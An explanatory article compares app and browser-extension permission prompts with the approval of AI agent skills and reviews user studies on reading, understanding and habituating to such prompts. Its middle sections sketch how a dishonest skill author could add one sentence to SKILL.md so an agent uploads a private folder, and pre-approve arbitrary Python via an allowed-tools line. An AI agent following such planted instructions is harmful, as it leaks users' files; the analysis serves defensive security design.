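# App and browser extension permission prompts as precedent for approving agent skills

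## What people approve when they add an app, a browser extension or an agent skill

A permission prompt is a message on a phone, browser or other platform that lets a person decide whether third-party software gets a certain kind of access, such as to the microphone or the contents of web pages. Ordinary users have seen these prompts since about 2008, and for most of that time researchers have measured how people respond to them. The newest software that people are asked to approve is the agent skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to do one kind of task. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using online services. Strangers write many of these skills, and some products have a person approve a skill before the agent uses it.

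It is hard to know yet whether approving an agent skill protects anyone, because skills date only from October 2025. Apps and browser extensions have a much longer record with a similar kind of approval. How far that record applies to skills depends on what people agree to in each case, which differs more than the dialogs do.

Platforms show permission prompts either before a person adds software or while it runs. An install-time prompt covers everything the software requests. A runtime prompt covers one kind of access, or one action, and appears the first time the software needs it or every time.

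### Android apps

Each Android app runs in a sandbox, an area with limited access to the rest of the phone. Google's *Request runtime permissions* explains how an app gets access to anything outside it. The developer first declares the permissions the app may need in its manifest, a file packaged with the app. The operating system enforces the manifest. *Android Permissions*, a 2012 paper by Felt, Ha and colleagues, gives the example of text messages, which an app can send only if it holds the SEND_SMS permission.

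From 2008 to 2015 people saw these declarations as a single list. Felt and colleagues described the two pages of the Android Market, as the official store was then called. The first held a description, reviews, screenshots and a "Download" button. Pressing the button led to a second page with the app's permissions, in three layers: a large heading for the category, a small label for the specific permission, and a details box that opened only on a tap and sometimes explained how a malicious app could abuse the access. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions. Whatever the list held, the person could accept all of it or cancel the installation. (Whether people read it is a separate matter.)

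Developers disliked the scheme too. According to CommonsWare's *Android 6.0's Runtime Permissions System* (2016), a guide for Android programmers, they could not mark a permission as optional, so they had to request everything up front, which produced a "scary list". Users could withdraw a permission only by uninstalling the app.

Google replaced the list with runtime prompts in Android 6.0. *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* (Lake, 2015), which announced the change to developers, explained that people would no longer have to accept a list before installing an app and could revoke a permission at any time in the phone's settings. Apps kept the manifest, but an app now waits until the person uses a feature that needs a permission, such as microphone access, and checks whether it already holds that permission. If it does not, it calls the operating system, which displays a dialog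 with the choices to allow or deny. Allowing the permission normally covers later uses as well, an arrangement known as ask on first use. If the person denies it, the app should carry on without the feature, so people no longer have to give up the app to refuse one permission.

The platform writes the text of this dialog, and the app cannot change it. Developers only choose from a fixed list of permissions. The dialog therefore shows what access the app is requesting but not why, so Google advises developers to explain the reason on a separate screen beforehand.

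Runtime prompts also cover less than the old list did. According to Google's *Permissions on Android*, permissions that pose little risk are still "install-time" permissions, which the system grants automatically and the store lists on the app's details page. Internet access is one of them. CommonsWare's *Requesting Permissions* calls it the biggest exception to the rule that such permissions have limited impact, and attributes its classification to the number of apps that want it. Current Android phones therefore ask users before an app records sound, but don't ask whether the app may send the recording anywhere.

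### Chrome extensions

Google's Chrome browser has kept the install-time prompt. An extension is a small program that adds functions to the browser. It too has a manifest, in which the developer lists the browser features it uses and the websites it works on. When a person clicks to add the extension, Chrome shows a short list of warnings for the more serious entries, with buttons to add the extension or cancel. Minor entries produce no warning. A developer can defer some requests until the extension is running, but the main decision comes before installation.

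The broadest common warning is "Read and change all your data on all websites". It appears when the manifest's list of sites covers every website. "Data" means nearly everything on the page. The extension can run a script inside each page the person opens, so it can read an email or an account balance, record what they type into a form, and alter the page before they see it. Many legitimate extensions need this access, such as a spelling checker, which has to work wherever people type.

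Chrome does let developers request access to only the current tab, and only after the user clicks the extension. This request triggers no warning. Since 2018, users have also been able to limit an installed extension to sites they choose, but the install prompt does not include this control, so they have to find it themselves after installing.

### Agent skills

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). Several dozen agent products have adopted it. The only file a skill must contain is SKILL.md. Its header, called the frontmatter, gives the skill's name and description and may include optional fields. The instructions below the header are written in ordinary language and can direct the agent to run a script from the skill's folder,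 fetch something from the internet, or read and write files.

Installing a skill only requires copying its folder to a place where the agent can find it. At the start of a session, in a step called discovery, the agent's software scans those places and puts each skill's name and description into the model's context, the text the model works from. When a request seems to match a description, the model loads the full instructions, which is called skill activation. It loads further files if the instructions refer to them. But the agent runs scripts without loading their source code. As Li and colleagues point out, only the script's output comes back, so the model acts on the results of a program it has not read.

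A product can ask a person to approve a skill's installation, its activation, or each action the agent takes afterwards, and the main products have made different choices.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, prompts the user at the first two points. According to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*, as of mid-2026, a person who installs a skill from a remote address confirms the source, and the agent must get permission again each time it tries to activate a skill. Google's *Agent Skills* says the second prompt shows the skill's name, its purpose, and the directory it will be able to access. If the user approves, Gemini CLI adds the text of SKILL.md to the conversation, and the agent may read the files in that directory. The skill stays active for the rest of the session.

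The first consent, given when a user installs a skill from an address, doesn't cover every skill. Gemini CLI also discovers skills stored inside a project, where teams commonly keep them alongside the code. Someone who downloads a colleague's project gets its skills without installing them separately, so the activation prompt is the only consent prompt they see for those skills.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the model more freedom. Anthropic says that by default either the person or Claude can invoke a skill, and Claude can do so whenever the skill looks relevant. The prompts a person sees depend on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network requests, and Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists the tool that loads skills as needing permission too. But in recent versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code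 editor start in auto mode, where Anthropic says a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. Claude can therefore load a skill from a project folder and follow its instructions without a person approving it.

Claude Code also has a trust dialog, which covers a whole project folder. Its role for skills has shrunk. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* stated that one security-relevant field in a project's skills took effect only after the person accepted the dialog. By October, Anthropic had documented that the field applies even in a non-interactive run in a folder the person has never trusted. Only a skill folder that is also a plugin, a larger package that can include other kinds of add-on, still has to wait for the person to accept the dialog.

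In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` field lists the tools that Claude may use *without a prompt* during the turn that invokes the skill. The field can be mistaken for a full list of what the skill may touch, like an Android manifest, but Claude can still call every other tool under the usual rules. The user's own deny and ask rules override the field. The pre-approval ends with the user's next message, although the skill's instructions stay in the conversation. Li and colleagues add that the standard does not require products to act on the field, and that Anthropic's own kit for building agents ignores it.

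The `allowed-tools` field matters most when a Claude Code skill also contains shell commands that run while the skill loads, before the model sees any of its text. Claude Code never prompts the user to approve these commands. Outside auto mode, the skill fails to activate if the permission rules do not already allow a command, but Anthropic notes that the skill can pre-approve the command through `allowed-tools`. So a skill's author can supply both the command and the permission to run it, unless the user's or the organisation's settings forbid it. Claude Code does not run such commands on a person's machine when the skill comes from their online Claude account.

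OpenAI's agent Codex follows a third pattern. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex matches skills to tasks by their descriptions, much as the other two do, and offers an installer that can download skills from other people's repositories. The document describes no consent step specific to skills. OpenAI instead controls Codex's actions through a sandbox mode, which limits what Codex can technically reach, and an approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask.

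### Whose boundary the approval opens

An Android app runs in a sandbox, and a permission lets it reach something outside. A skill usually has no sandbox of its own. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of ambient authority, access that a skill inherits from the agent's session without requesting it. If the agent can use the shell, the person's files, the network and stored passwords, a skill's instructions can tell it to use all of them. Installing the skill lets a stranger's text direct privileges the session already has, without adding new ones.

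Li and colleagues express the gap with two sets. Let A be all the actions open to the agent and D the actions that a skill declares, in its description and its optional fields. The person approves D, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything in A, and nothing in the standard requires D to be complete. For an Android app the corresponding sum comes out differently. If the manifest declares D and the person grants only part of it, the app can use that part and whatever the system grants automatically, and the operating system refuses the rest. (Several researchers have proposed manifests that would give skills a binding D.)

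Li and colleagues argue that one approval at installation covers every later session and every later version of the skill. That is a fair reading of the standard, but it isn't true of every product, since Gemini CLI asks again at each activation. A sandbox can also shrink A, but a sandbox of this kind applies to the whole session, so a skill for formatting dates gets the same reach as a skill for deploying software to a company's servers.

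The second difference is that an agent follows a skill's text as instructions, while an app's store description is advertising that the phone does not act on. Even a skill with no scripts can have the agent delete or upload files using the agent's own tools. This difference also affects the prompt, because Android's dialog describes a kind of access in the platform's words, while a skill's description is written by its author. The model uses that same description to decide whether to load the skill.

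### One note-taking tool in three forms

A meeting-notes tool could be an app, a browser extension or an agent skill. The app would record sound and look up participants in the phone's contacts. The extension would save passages from any web page. The skill would have the agent sort rough notes into folders with a short Python script.

| Form | When a person decides | What the prompt shows | What the tool can then reach |
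|---|---|---|---|
| App on Android 2.2 | Before installing | A list with sound recording, contacts and internet access | All three, until the person uninstalls it |
| App on Android 6 or later | On first recording; on first looking up a contact | One kind of access at a time, to allow or deny | Whatever the person allowed, plus the internet |
| Chrome extension | Before installing | "Read and change all your data on all websites" | The contents of every ordinary web page the person opens |
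| Skill in Gemini CLI | On installing from a remote address; at each activation | The source; later the name, purpose and directory | Its own folder and, through the agent, what the session can reach |
| Skill in Claude Code, auto mode | Usually not at all | Usually nothing, since the classifier stands in | Through the agent, what the session can reach |

Suppose the author is dishonest and wants the user's private documents. The app can upload recordings and contacts, but it cannot open messages in a separate email app, because none of its permissions give it access to another app's sandbox. The extension can read those messages if the user opens them in the browser, but it normally cannot go through the files on the computer's disk or start other programs.

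To make the notes backup skill steal files, an attacker may only need to add a sentence to SKILL.md telling the agent to include the contents of a certain folder in the backup. The model may refuse, and Claude Code has a classifier meant partly to block actions that seem to come from hostile text. In a mode that asks about individual commands, the user can also reject the command. But the prompt to approve the skill wouldn't reveal the added instruction. Gemini CLI would show the same name, purpose and directory for the honest and dishonest versions. A dishonest app can also request permissions that look innocent, but those permissions still limit what it can steal.

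In Claude Code's Manual mode, the skill's author could also remove some of the user's later chances to refuse. The sorting script needs Python, so the skill might reasonably include the line `allowed-tools: Bash(python3 *)`. Anthropic used the same line in a sample skill that draws a map of a codebase. The asterisk stands for anything that follows, so for that turn the line pre-approves the sorting script and any other Python program the skill's text tells the agent to run.

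## Surveys and laboratory studies of who reads and understands permission prompts

A permission prompt protects people only if it changes what they do. Felt and colleagues used Wogalter's Communication-Human Information Processing model, which comes from research on warnings, to divide this process into five steps for Android's old install-time permission list. The person must notice the list and pay attention long enough to read it, understand what the permissions allow, believe that the list describes a real risk, care about that risk, and cancel the installation.

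Each step depends on the one before, so a failure at any step stops the list from protecting the user. Clearer wording can't help someone who never looks at the list. Someone who looks but thinks "read phone state and identity" covers only whether the phone is switched on has no reason to worry about tracking, however much they value privacy. If half of all users noticed the list, half of those understood it and half of those acted on it, the list would protect one user in eight.

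In autumn 2011, Felt's team measured whether people noticed, understood and acted on permission prompts. They didn't measure belief or motivation because most people had already failed at an earlier step, but other researchers have studied parts of both.

### Noticing the prompt

Felt's team ran two studies, using each to check the other. For the first, they advertised a survey inside Android apps in the United States and Canada, offered a free song for completing it, and got 308 usable responses. Of the respondents, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app.

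People tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys, so the team also watched 25 people install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop in the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. They asked each person to find and install a coupon app while thinking aloud, a task they chose because all the top search results requested several permissions. After the person passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

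The team assessed attention in 24 of the 25 participants, leaving out one who had never installed an app without help. Four (17%) had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten (42%) did not know that the list existed. Two of those last ten had mistaken it for legal terms of use. Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Later experimenters studied this loss of attention by repeating prompts.

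The match between the two 17% figures is weak evidence for the exact share, because with only 24 people, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. The finding that most people did not read the list holds across that range.

*A Conundrum of Permissions* (Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 20 Android users in Pittsburgh and Seattle in the summer of 2011. Many said they read or at least skimmed the permission screens fairly regularly, which appears to conflict with the laboratory result from Felt's team. The paper's abstract accordingly describes the screens as generally read, but its conclusion describes them as largely ignored. The laboratory result deserves more weight on this point because Felt's team watched users install an app, while Kelley's team recorded what users said about their habits.

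Awareness of permission prompts was also patchy among browser extension users. Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues (2021) surveyed 353 of them online, mostly in the European Union, for *Understanding Users’ Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*. When shown Chrome's permission dialog, 34.8% recalled seeing it or one like it, 28.3% said they had not, and the rest could not remember. Most had probably clicked through such a dialog, since 85% used an ad-blocker, which normally needs access to every website. Failing to remember a dialog doesn't prove that someone ignored it, but it gives little reason to think they read it carefully.

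### Understanding what it allows

In Felt's survey, each respondent answered three quiz questions drawn from a set of eleven. Each question showed a permission, worded as on the phone, and respondents ticked everything they thought it allowed an app to do. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, eight (3%) got them all right. The average respondent got 21% right.

An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. Just over half of the answers contained at least one correct option, so many people had a rough idea of a permission but misjudged how much it allowed. Android's headings contributed to these errors. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought it let an app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who thought it let an app make calls.

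Felt's team expected people to do better with an app they knew. In the coffee shop, the team asked each participant to explain the permissions of a recently used app, and participants explained an average of 39% of them correctly. The team then asked whether that app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing.

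Twenty-one people had chosen an app that could not send texts, and 11 of them thought it could. Some reasoned that an app with internet access must be able to send a message. People can tell that an app cannot do something only if they know Android has a separate permission for it and notice that the permission is missing from the list. One man who had done some Android programming made the same mistake because he did not know whether texting had its own permission.

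An agent skill need not declare everything it can do, so even an expert could not draw conclusions from what it leaves undeclared. Someone might read the directory in Gemini CLI's activation prompt as the limit of what the skill can touch, and so underestimate its reach. No study covered here has tested how people read that prompt.

In interviews, Kelley and colleagues asked people to explain ten permissions as if to a less technical friend. None understood all ten, and most just repeated the words on the screen. They explained contacts and precise location fairly well but did badly with "act as an account authenticator", which several found frightening without knowing what it meant.

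Extension users knew about risks in general but had trouble applying that knowledge to their own software. Kariryaa and colleagues asked whether an installed ad-blocker could read the passwords a person uses on websites. About 10% said yes, 40% said no, and the rest did not know. Later in the survey, 54% agreed that a browser extension could read usernames and passwords and store them on an outside server. The researchers attributed this to people learning what extensions can do from the ones they use. A password manager obviously handles passwords, but an ad-blocker with similar permissions seems only to remove advertisements. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since the later ones described a series of things an extension might do.

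Reading the dialog helped a little. Kariryaa's team showed each person the dialog from Chrome, Firefox or Safari and repeated the questions. The average score on five scenarios that the permissions made possible rose from 1.69 to 2.05, on a scale from −5 to +5, and 30% of people still scored zero or less. The gain may overstate what people learned, because someone who had only become more suspicious and answered "yes" every time would have received full marks.

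Safari's dialog did worst, with an average of 1.29, although it was the most concrete, naming passwords, phone numbers and credit cards as things the extension could read. People who saw it recognised the danger to passwords about as often as those who saw the other dialogs, but were less likely to realise that the extension could also replace advertisements or shopping links. Examples in a prompt can apparently make people think that the permission covers nothing else.

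### Understanding after the move to runtime prompts

Letting people grant permissions one at a time was already a popular proposal in 2012, but Felt's team advised against it until people understood permissions better. They expected it to add complexity without adding control, but Google made the change in 2015.

In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understood permissions under the new system. They recruited 359 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them real permission dialogs from Android phones or iPhones. Only 6.1% correctly answered all four questions about what an app could do once they allowed the request.

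That is about twice the share in Felt's survey, but the two results aren't comparable because Shen's team asked more questions, recruited people differently and tested other wordings. Their result does show that timing a request well is not enough to make most people understand it.

Runtime dialogs are hard to understand partly because each one describes a whole group of permissions in one sentence. Android's request to "make and manage phone calls" also let an app read the phone's unique ID, which advertisers can use to track people. Most respondents (76.5%) missed this. On Android, 80.5% of answers about location were completely correct, compared with 8.3% for contacts, where the permission also revealed the user's Google account address. Respondents tended to make more mistakes about groups with more permissions, but there were too few groups to rule out chance.

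Better wording can greatly improve people's understanding of a single point. By the time of the survey, the iPhone's location dialog let users allow access only while the app was in use. Shen's team found that 83% of iPhone respondents understood that "always allow" included access in the background. They contrast this with a 2013 study, conducted before the dialog had that choice, in which 17% knew that apps in the background could have the same access as the app on screen. The samples differ, but the gap is wide enough that the new choice probably explains much of it.

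Runtime prompts did not cover every app either. Shen's team also released an app that showed people their permission settings and, with their consent, collected those settings from 4,636 Android phones in 2018. On 61.8% of the phones, at least one app targeted an older version of Android and so received all its permissions at installation, though people who install a permission checker are not typical phone users. In the survey, 38.3% of Android users wrongly expected such an app to ask again later. Google has since restricted new apps that target older versions of Android.

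To see whether understanding affects decisions, Shen's team conducted a second survey in which 1,200 people responded to permission requests from invented apps and were then tested on what the permissions meant. When an app for paying gas and electricity bills requested location, 73.7% of Android users who understood the permission allowed it, compared with 82.7% of those who misunderstood it. For a carpool app that requested the calendar, the figures were 58.4% and 66.0%. For a restaurant app that requested contacts, the team found no reliable difference. People who understood the first two requests were somewhat more cautious, but most of those who understood the bill-paying app's request still allowed it. Participants had no real data at stake, so their actual choices might differ.

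### Believing in the risk and acting on it

All 20 people Kelley's team interviewed believed, or hoped, that someone checked apps before they appeared in the Android Market. Some thought the checks included tests with users or searches for copyright violations. According to Kelley's team, no such checks took place at the time. Anyone who assumes that an expert has already approved an app has little reason to treat the permission list as a warning.

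iPhone users put misplaced trust in a different part of the prompt. Apple requires developers to explain each request, and the explanation appears inside the system's own dialog. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 54.7% of iPhone users did not realise that the developer had written it, and most of these thought it came from the system. The same confusion could easily arise with Gemini CLI's prompt, which shows the skill author's own description.

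In *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) surveyed 309 phone users in the United Kingdom and found that 31.4% saw no harm in permissions. Most respondents thought they were responsible for deciding whether to grant one. Yet 57.9% had never revoked a permission, because they saw no reason to, did not know how, or had never thought of it.

This does not mean that users are satisfied. Only two of the 20 people Shen's team interviewed regularly reviewed their settings, and eight said they never would. When the researchers had them look, five quickly noticed access they had not expected an app to have. One asked why WhatsApp had their location. Being able to revoke a permission later is therefore a weak safeguard against a careless first answer, because people have to look for a problem they don't know they have.

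Even a user who reads a prompt carefully may be judging a request that the app's developer doesn't fully understand. Tahaei and colleagues also interviewed 19 app developers. Some requested several overlapping permissions because they were unsure which one they needed and wanted to avoid crashes. Others found that third-party code in their apps added requests they had not expected.

Surveys are least reliable on the last step, whether people act on permissions. In Felt's survey, 56.7% of respondents claimed to have decided against an app because of its permissions. The question came after the quiz, which had put permissions on their minds, and the "yes" answers were listed first. In the laboratory group, the researchers asked for details of the occasion, and only five of 25 people (20%) could give any. Two more thought they had probably done it. The groups differed, but most of the gap probably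 comes from asking for details. Field records are a better source for how often people refuse real requests.

Of the five people who had cancelled an installation because of permissions, one could not explain any permission correctly and another explained two out of seven. A person can evidently reject an app out of vague unease, and may be right to, but that unease doesn't help them tell a harmful app from a harmless one. Only two of the 25 people paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had ever cancelled an installation because of them.

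### Choices made before the prompt

These studies mostly treat the prompt as the moment of decision. Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *From Discovery to Decisions*, asked 19 Android users in the United States to describe the whole process, from needing an app to answering its first permission request. Many of them made the important choices before the prompt appeared.

Participants typically realised they needed something, heard about an app or searched for one, compared candidates, and saw a permission request only after installing one. Fifteen of the 19 routinely checked ratings, reviews or download counts. Almost all ignored the section of the store page where developers describe how they handle data.

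Why people installed an app and where they got it also affected how they responded to its requests. When a friend had recommended the app, people assumed the friend had already checked it, and they approved its requests with little thought. When a bank, an employer or a child's sports club required the app, people saw little point in refusing a permission, since they would lose the service. Coupons and rewards persuaded some people to accept requests they otherwise disliked. People who installed apps from outside the official store knew this was risky and relied on advice from online communities.

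Fourteen people still described checking whether a request made sense for the app's purpose, and one deleted the app for an ear-cleaning camera because it requested access to her contacts. Three admitted that they barely looked at the prompts.

These accounts are from memory, and people may remember their choices as more deliberate than they were. Interviews with 19 people also can't establish that a recommendation causes someone to approve a request. But they are a reason to doubt that studying the dialog alone can explain people's answers.

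If these earlier steps matter, a person whose agent finds a skill is in an unusual position. Suppose someone asks an agent to turn meeting notes into a report, and the agent proposes a skill from the project folder. The person first learns of the skill from the prompt, without having looked for one, compared it with others, read a review or heard about it from a friend. This is an inference from how people choose apps, since none of the 19 was in this situation.

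It could lead to better or worse decisions. People would lose most of the information they normally use and have only a name and the author's description. But they also would not see a friend's recommendation or a high rating, both of which made app users less careful. My guess is that people would trust the agent as they would a friend's recommendation, assuming it has checked the skill when it may only have matched a description to a task.

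### Whether attentive people protect the rest

Felt's team raised the possibility that the few people who read and understand permission warnings could help those who don't by writing bad reviews of apps that request too much. Five of their 25 laboratory participants knew about permissions and could explain at least 70% of those they saw, although none had formal technical training.

Twenty-two of the 25 participants consulted reviews while choosing a coupon app, and six said they had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. One man never read the permissions but avoided apps that reviewers said drained the battery.

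The few users who pay attention to permissions may not warn others about them in reviews. Shen's team read the 1,000 reviews ranked most helpful for a popular free game and found that 14 concerned permissions. Someone who read ten of the 1,000 would most likely have seen none of those 14. One game is limited evidence, and other apps may draw more complaints. Reviews can also help by putting pressure on developers. Riyadh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nguyen and colleagues that linked about 61% of privacy-related app updates to feedback in user reviews.

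Attentive users can read an agent skill's instructions in ordinary language, which they couldn't do with an app's code, although any scripts would still require a programmer. But they also need somewhere to post a warning, and a skill that arrives inside a colleague's project may have no review page. Even if there is one, a person whose agent chose the skill has not needed to visit it.

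## Experiments on repeated prompts and on prompt design

Three of the people Felt's team watched installing apps said they had stopped reading Android's permission list. Interviews can reveal a change like that but can't establish its cause. Experimenters can get closer by repeating a prompt, changing one feature of it, and comparing people randomly assigned to each version.

### What habituation is and how researchers measure it

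Habituation is the decline in response to a stimulus as it recurs. According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), the brain forms a model of a warning the first time a person sees it. It then unconsciously compares later warnings with that model and pays less attention to those that match. This is a problem for permission prompts because the one dangerous request appears in the same format as all the harmless ones.

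In an appendix, Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit. Clicking "accept" is a habit that people learn because it has always led to the app. Habituation affects whether they take in the prompt at all. A new design might restore someone's attention without changing the habit of accepting.

People don't notice themselves habituating, so researchers learn little by asking them about it. Instead, they use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to look for a weaker response in the brain's visual areas, or eye tracking to count fixations, the brief pauses of the eye as it moves over an image. They also measure behaviour, such as whether a person spots a changed instruction or refuses a request they know to be bad. Brain scans and eye tracking can't replace the behavioural measures, because someone may barely glance at a familiar warning and still refuse a bad request.

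### A week of brain scans and three weeks of installing apps

Vance's team used all of these methods except the changed instruction. In their first experiment, 15 people from an American university spent about half an hour in a scanner on each of five consecutive days. Every day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. Twenty of the images were warnings that appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty warnings appeared just as often but varied each time, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The remaining images were ordinary software screens, including some new ones each day so that the team could separate habituation from tiredness.

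Both measures fell as the warnings recurred, within each day and across the week. The average number of fixations per image dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. It also recovered overnight by about 0.4 fixations on average, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

Viewing 160 warnings a day in a scanner is unrealistic, so the team ran a second experiment in more normal conditions. They built a website that looked like an independent app store. Each weekday for three weeks, students chose three apps from it, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. The store displayed a list of permissions before each download. The researchers told the students not to install any app that requested any of four permissions: to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time,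 or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw 7,248 permission lists, or just under five each per weekday. Of these lists, 2,695 contained a forbidden permission. The list always had the same design for 55 students, while the store changed the list's appearance each time for the other 47, using 16 variants, half of them animated.

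Students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end of the three weeks. By then the gap between the two groups had grown, with students refusing 55% under the unchanging design and 76% under the changing one.

In the team's statistical model, each extra list lowered the odds of refusal only slightly, multiplying them by about 0.973 for students with the unchanging design. Those students' odds of refusal began at about eight to one. Fifteen days at 4.74 lists a day makes about 71 lists, which brings the odds down to a little over one to one, or a refusal rate of about 54%.

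A break of a day or more without warnings also helped here, roughly doubling the odds of refusing a risky app. That estimate is imprecise, though, and is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

The decline has other possible explanations. Students who refused an app had to find another, and nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky one. Some may have tired of searching, and others may have stopped believing in the danger, as Vance's team acknowledges. The difference between the groups is firmer evidence, since both faced the same conditions.

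The students also knew in advance which permissions to refuse. They only had to spot one of four phrases and did not have to decide whether a travel app had a good reason to record sound, so the experiment tested attention more than judgement. A prompt whose design changes would presumably be less help to the people in Felt's survey, most of whom did not understand what the permissions allowed.

Gemini CLI asks for consent each time the agent tries to activate a skill. Someone who uses five skills a day would see that prompt about as often as the students saw theirs, and with the same three items in it. Asking every time gives people more chances to refuse, but if skill prompts work like these lists, each prompt would be slightly less effective than the one before. People would also get less practice at refusing than the students did, because more than a third of the students' lists were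 risky.

### Carry-over from other dialogs

People can be habituated to a warning they have never seen. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues paid 600 online workers to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a notice showed their score and they had to click "continue". Once, a browser security message appeared instead of the notice. Half of the participants saw it after their first picture, before any notices, and half saw it after 14 notices.

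The people who had clicked through the notices paid less attention to the warning, judging by their mouse movements, and were less likely to heed it. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the notice. The closest match was a copy of Firefox's request for the user's location. Some participants saw a deliberately odd-looking message instead, which let the researchers rule out tiredness as the cause.

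An earlier field experiment suggests that years of seeing dialogs from other software can have the same effect. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and button text that presented the decision as voluntary lowered the rate of consent. Users accepted the dialog more readily the more it looked like a software licence agreement.

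Böhme and Köpsell concluded that compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept any similar dialog. They randomised the look of the dialog but not users' past experience of licences, so this explanation is a plausible inference. The users responded this way even though they had gone out of their way to install a privacy tool.

*The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme, 2011) concludes that every false alarm or needless question uses up attention that other prompts need, and that whoever added the question doesn't suffer the loss. The same concern applies to Chrome's quieter prompts for requests that people mostly refuse, and to agents. If an agent uses the same kind of box to ask about running a harmless command and activating a stranger's skill, people learn from the first request to skip the second, and long coding sessions contain many harmless commands.

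### Forcing attention to the decisive field

People can still click straight through a prompt whose design changes. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (*Your Attention Please*, 2013) tested designs that block approval until the person has dealt with the most important part of the dialog. In one, the button stayed inactive for a few seconds while an animation drew attention to that part. In another, people had to move the mouse across the text, and in the most demanding version they had to retype it.

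In the first experiment, 2,277 online workers who thought they were reviewing games saw a fake dialog asking them to install Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some workers and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

| Dialog | Installed from the real publisher | Installed from the false publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 of 101 (63%) | 53 of 87 (61%) |
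| Retype the publisher's name | 50 of 84 (60%) | 31 of 96 (32%) |

With the ordinary dialog, the false name made almost no difference to installations. Retyping halved the bad installations and hardly affected the good ones.

Yet 31 people installed the software after typing out the false name, and 23 of them could pick the name from a list afterwards, so inattention does not explain their decision. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling and gone ahead often said that their antivirus software would protect them. Like the people Kelley's team interviewed about the Android Market, they assumed that something else was checking the software.

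The second experiment, which tested a permission request, was less encouraging. A game asked for access either to a website cookie or to every file on the computer. With the ordinary dialog, 57% of people allowed the cookie and 51% allowed the files. Among people who had to retype the permission, only 23% and 7% did. Each retyping group had only about 30 people. Still, retyping seems to have stopped many people from granting the harmless cookie request, probably because it was a nuisance, so a low approval rate is poor evidence that people are choosing well.

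In the third experiment, to get people thoroughly used to the dialog, the team asked 878 workers to dismiss it as many times as possible in five minutes. A line of text in the dialog counted how many they had dismissed so far. Halfway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of those with the plain dialog followed it the first time, and about six in ten never did. With the blocking designs, 44% to 74% followed it the first time, and retyping had the highest rate.

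Yellow text on a black background had worked surprisingly well in the first experiment, where people saw the dialog once. After repetition, at most 20% of people shown that design noticed the change. A design can therefore look better in a test with a single viewing than it will be after a month of use. In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) varied the number of repetitions and found that more frequent exposure cut the share of people who noticed the change to about a third.

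Participants in these repetition tests had little to lose. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test and then added money, in studies with 1,236 people. Participants earned a small bonus each time they correctly clicked through a harmless warning, but lost everything they had earned if they clicked through a real one. The researchers paid everyone the full amount in the end. People still habituated, and forcing them to sweep the mouse across the text still helped. The money reduced mistakes, and a first loss made people more careful for a short time.

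People might then be more attentive when the stakes are real than they were in the unpaid tests. But Busse's participants learned of their mistakes immediately, while someone whose notes skill quietly copies a folder to a stranger may never find out, and so may never learn to be more careful.

These designs also depend on the prompt having a decisive field to draw attention to. Bravo-Lillo's team chose the publisher's name because a certificate authority has to vouch for it, while a developer can call the program anything. A skill's author likewise picks both its name and its description. Making people retype a malicious skill's name, such as "notes-backup", would only ensure that they had read a word the attacker chose. The remote address that Gemini CLI shows at installation is a better candidate because it at least identifies where the skill came from.

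### Facts before the choice, and reasons during it

Other researchers changed what information people get and when they get it. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013) designed a short "Privacy Facts" panel for an app's store page. People could read it while they were still choosing, whereas Android's own list of permissions appeared only after they had picked an app. In tests with 20 people in a laboratory and 366 online, they found that the panel helped people choose apps that requested fewer permissions.

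People can easily act on such a panel when a similar app asks for less access. By the time they see an install prompt, refusing means starting the search again. An agent that proposes a single skill puts the person in the same position as an install prompt does. It could offer two or three skills side by side, but the comparison would need reliable facts about each one's access, which skills are not required to declare.

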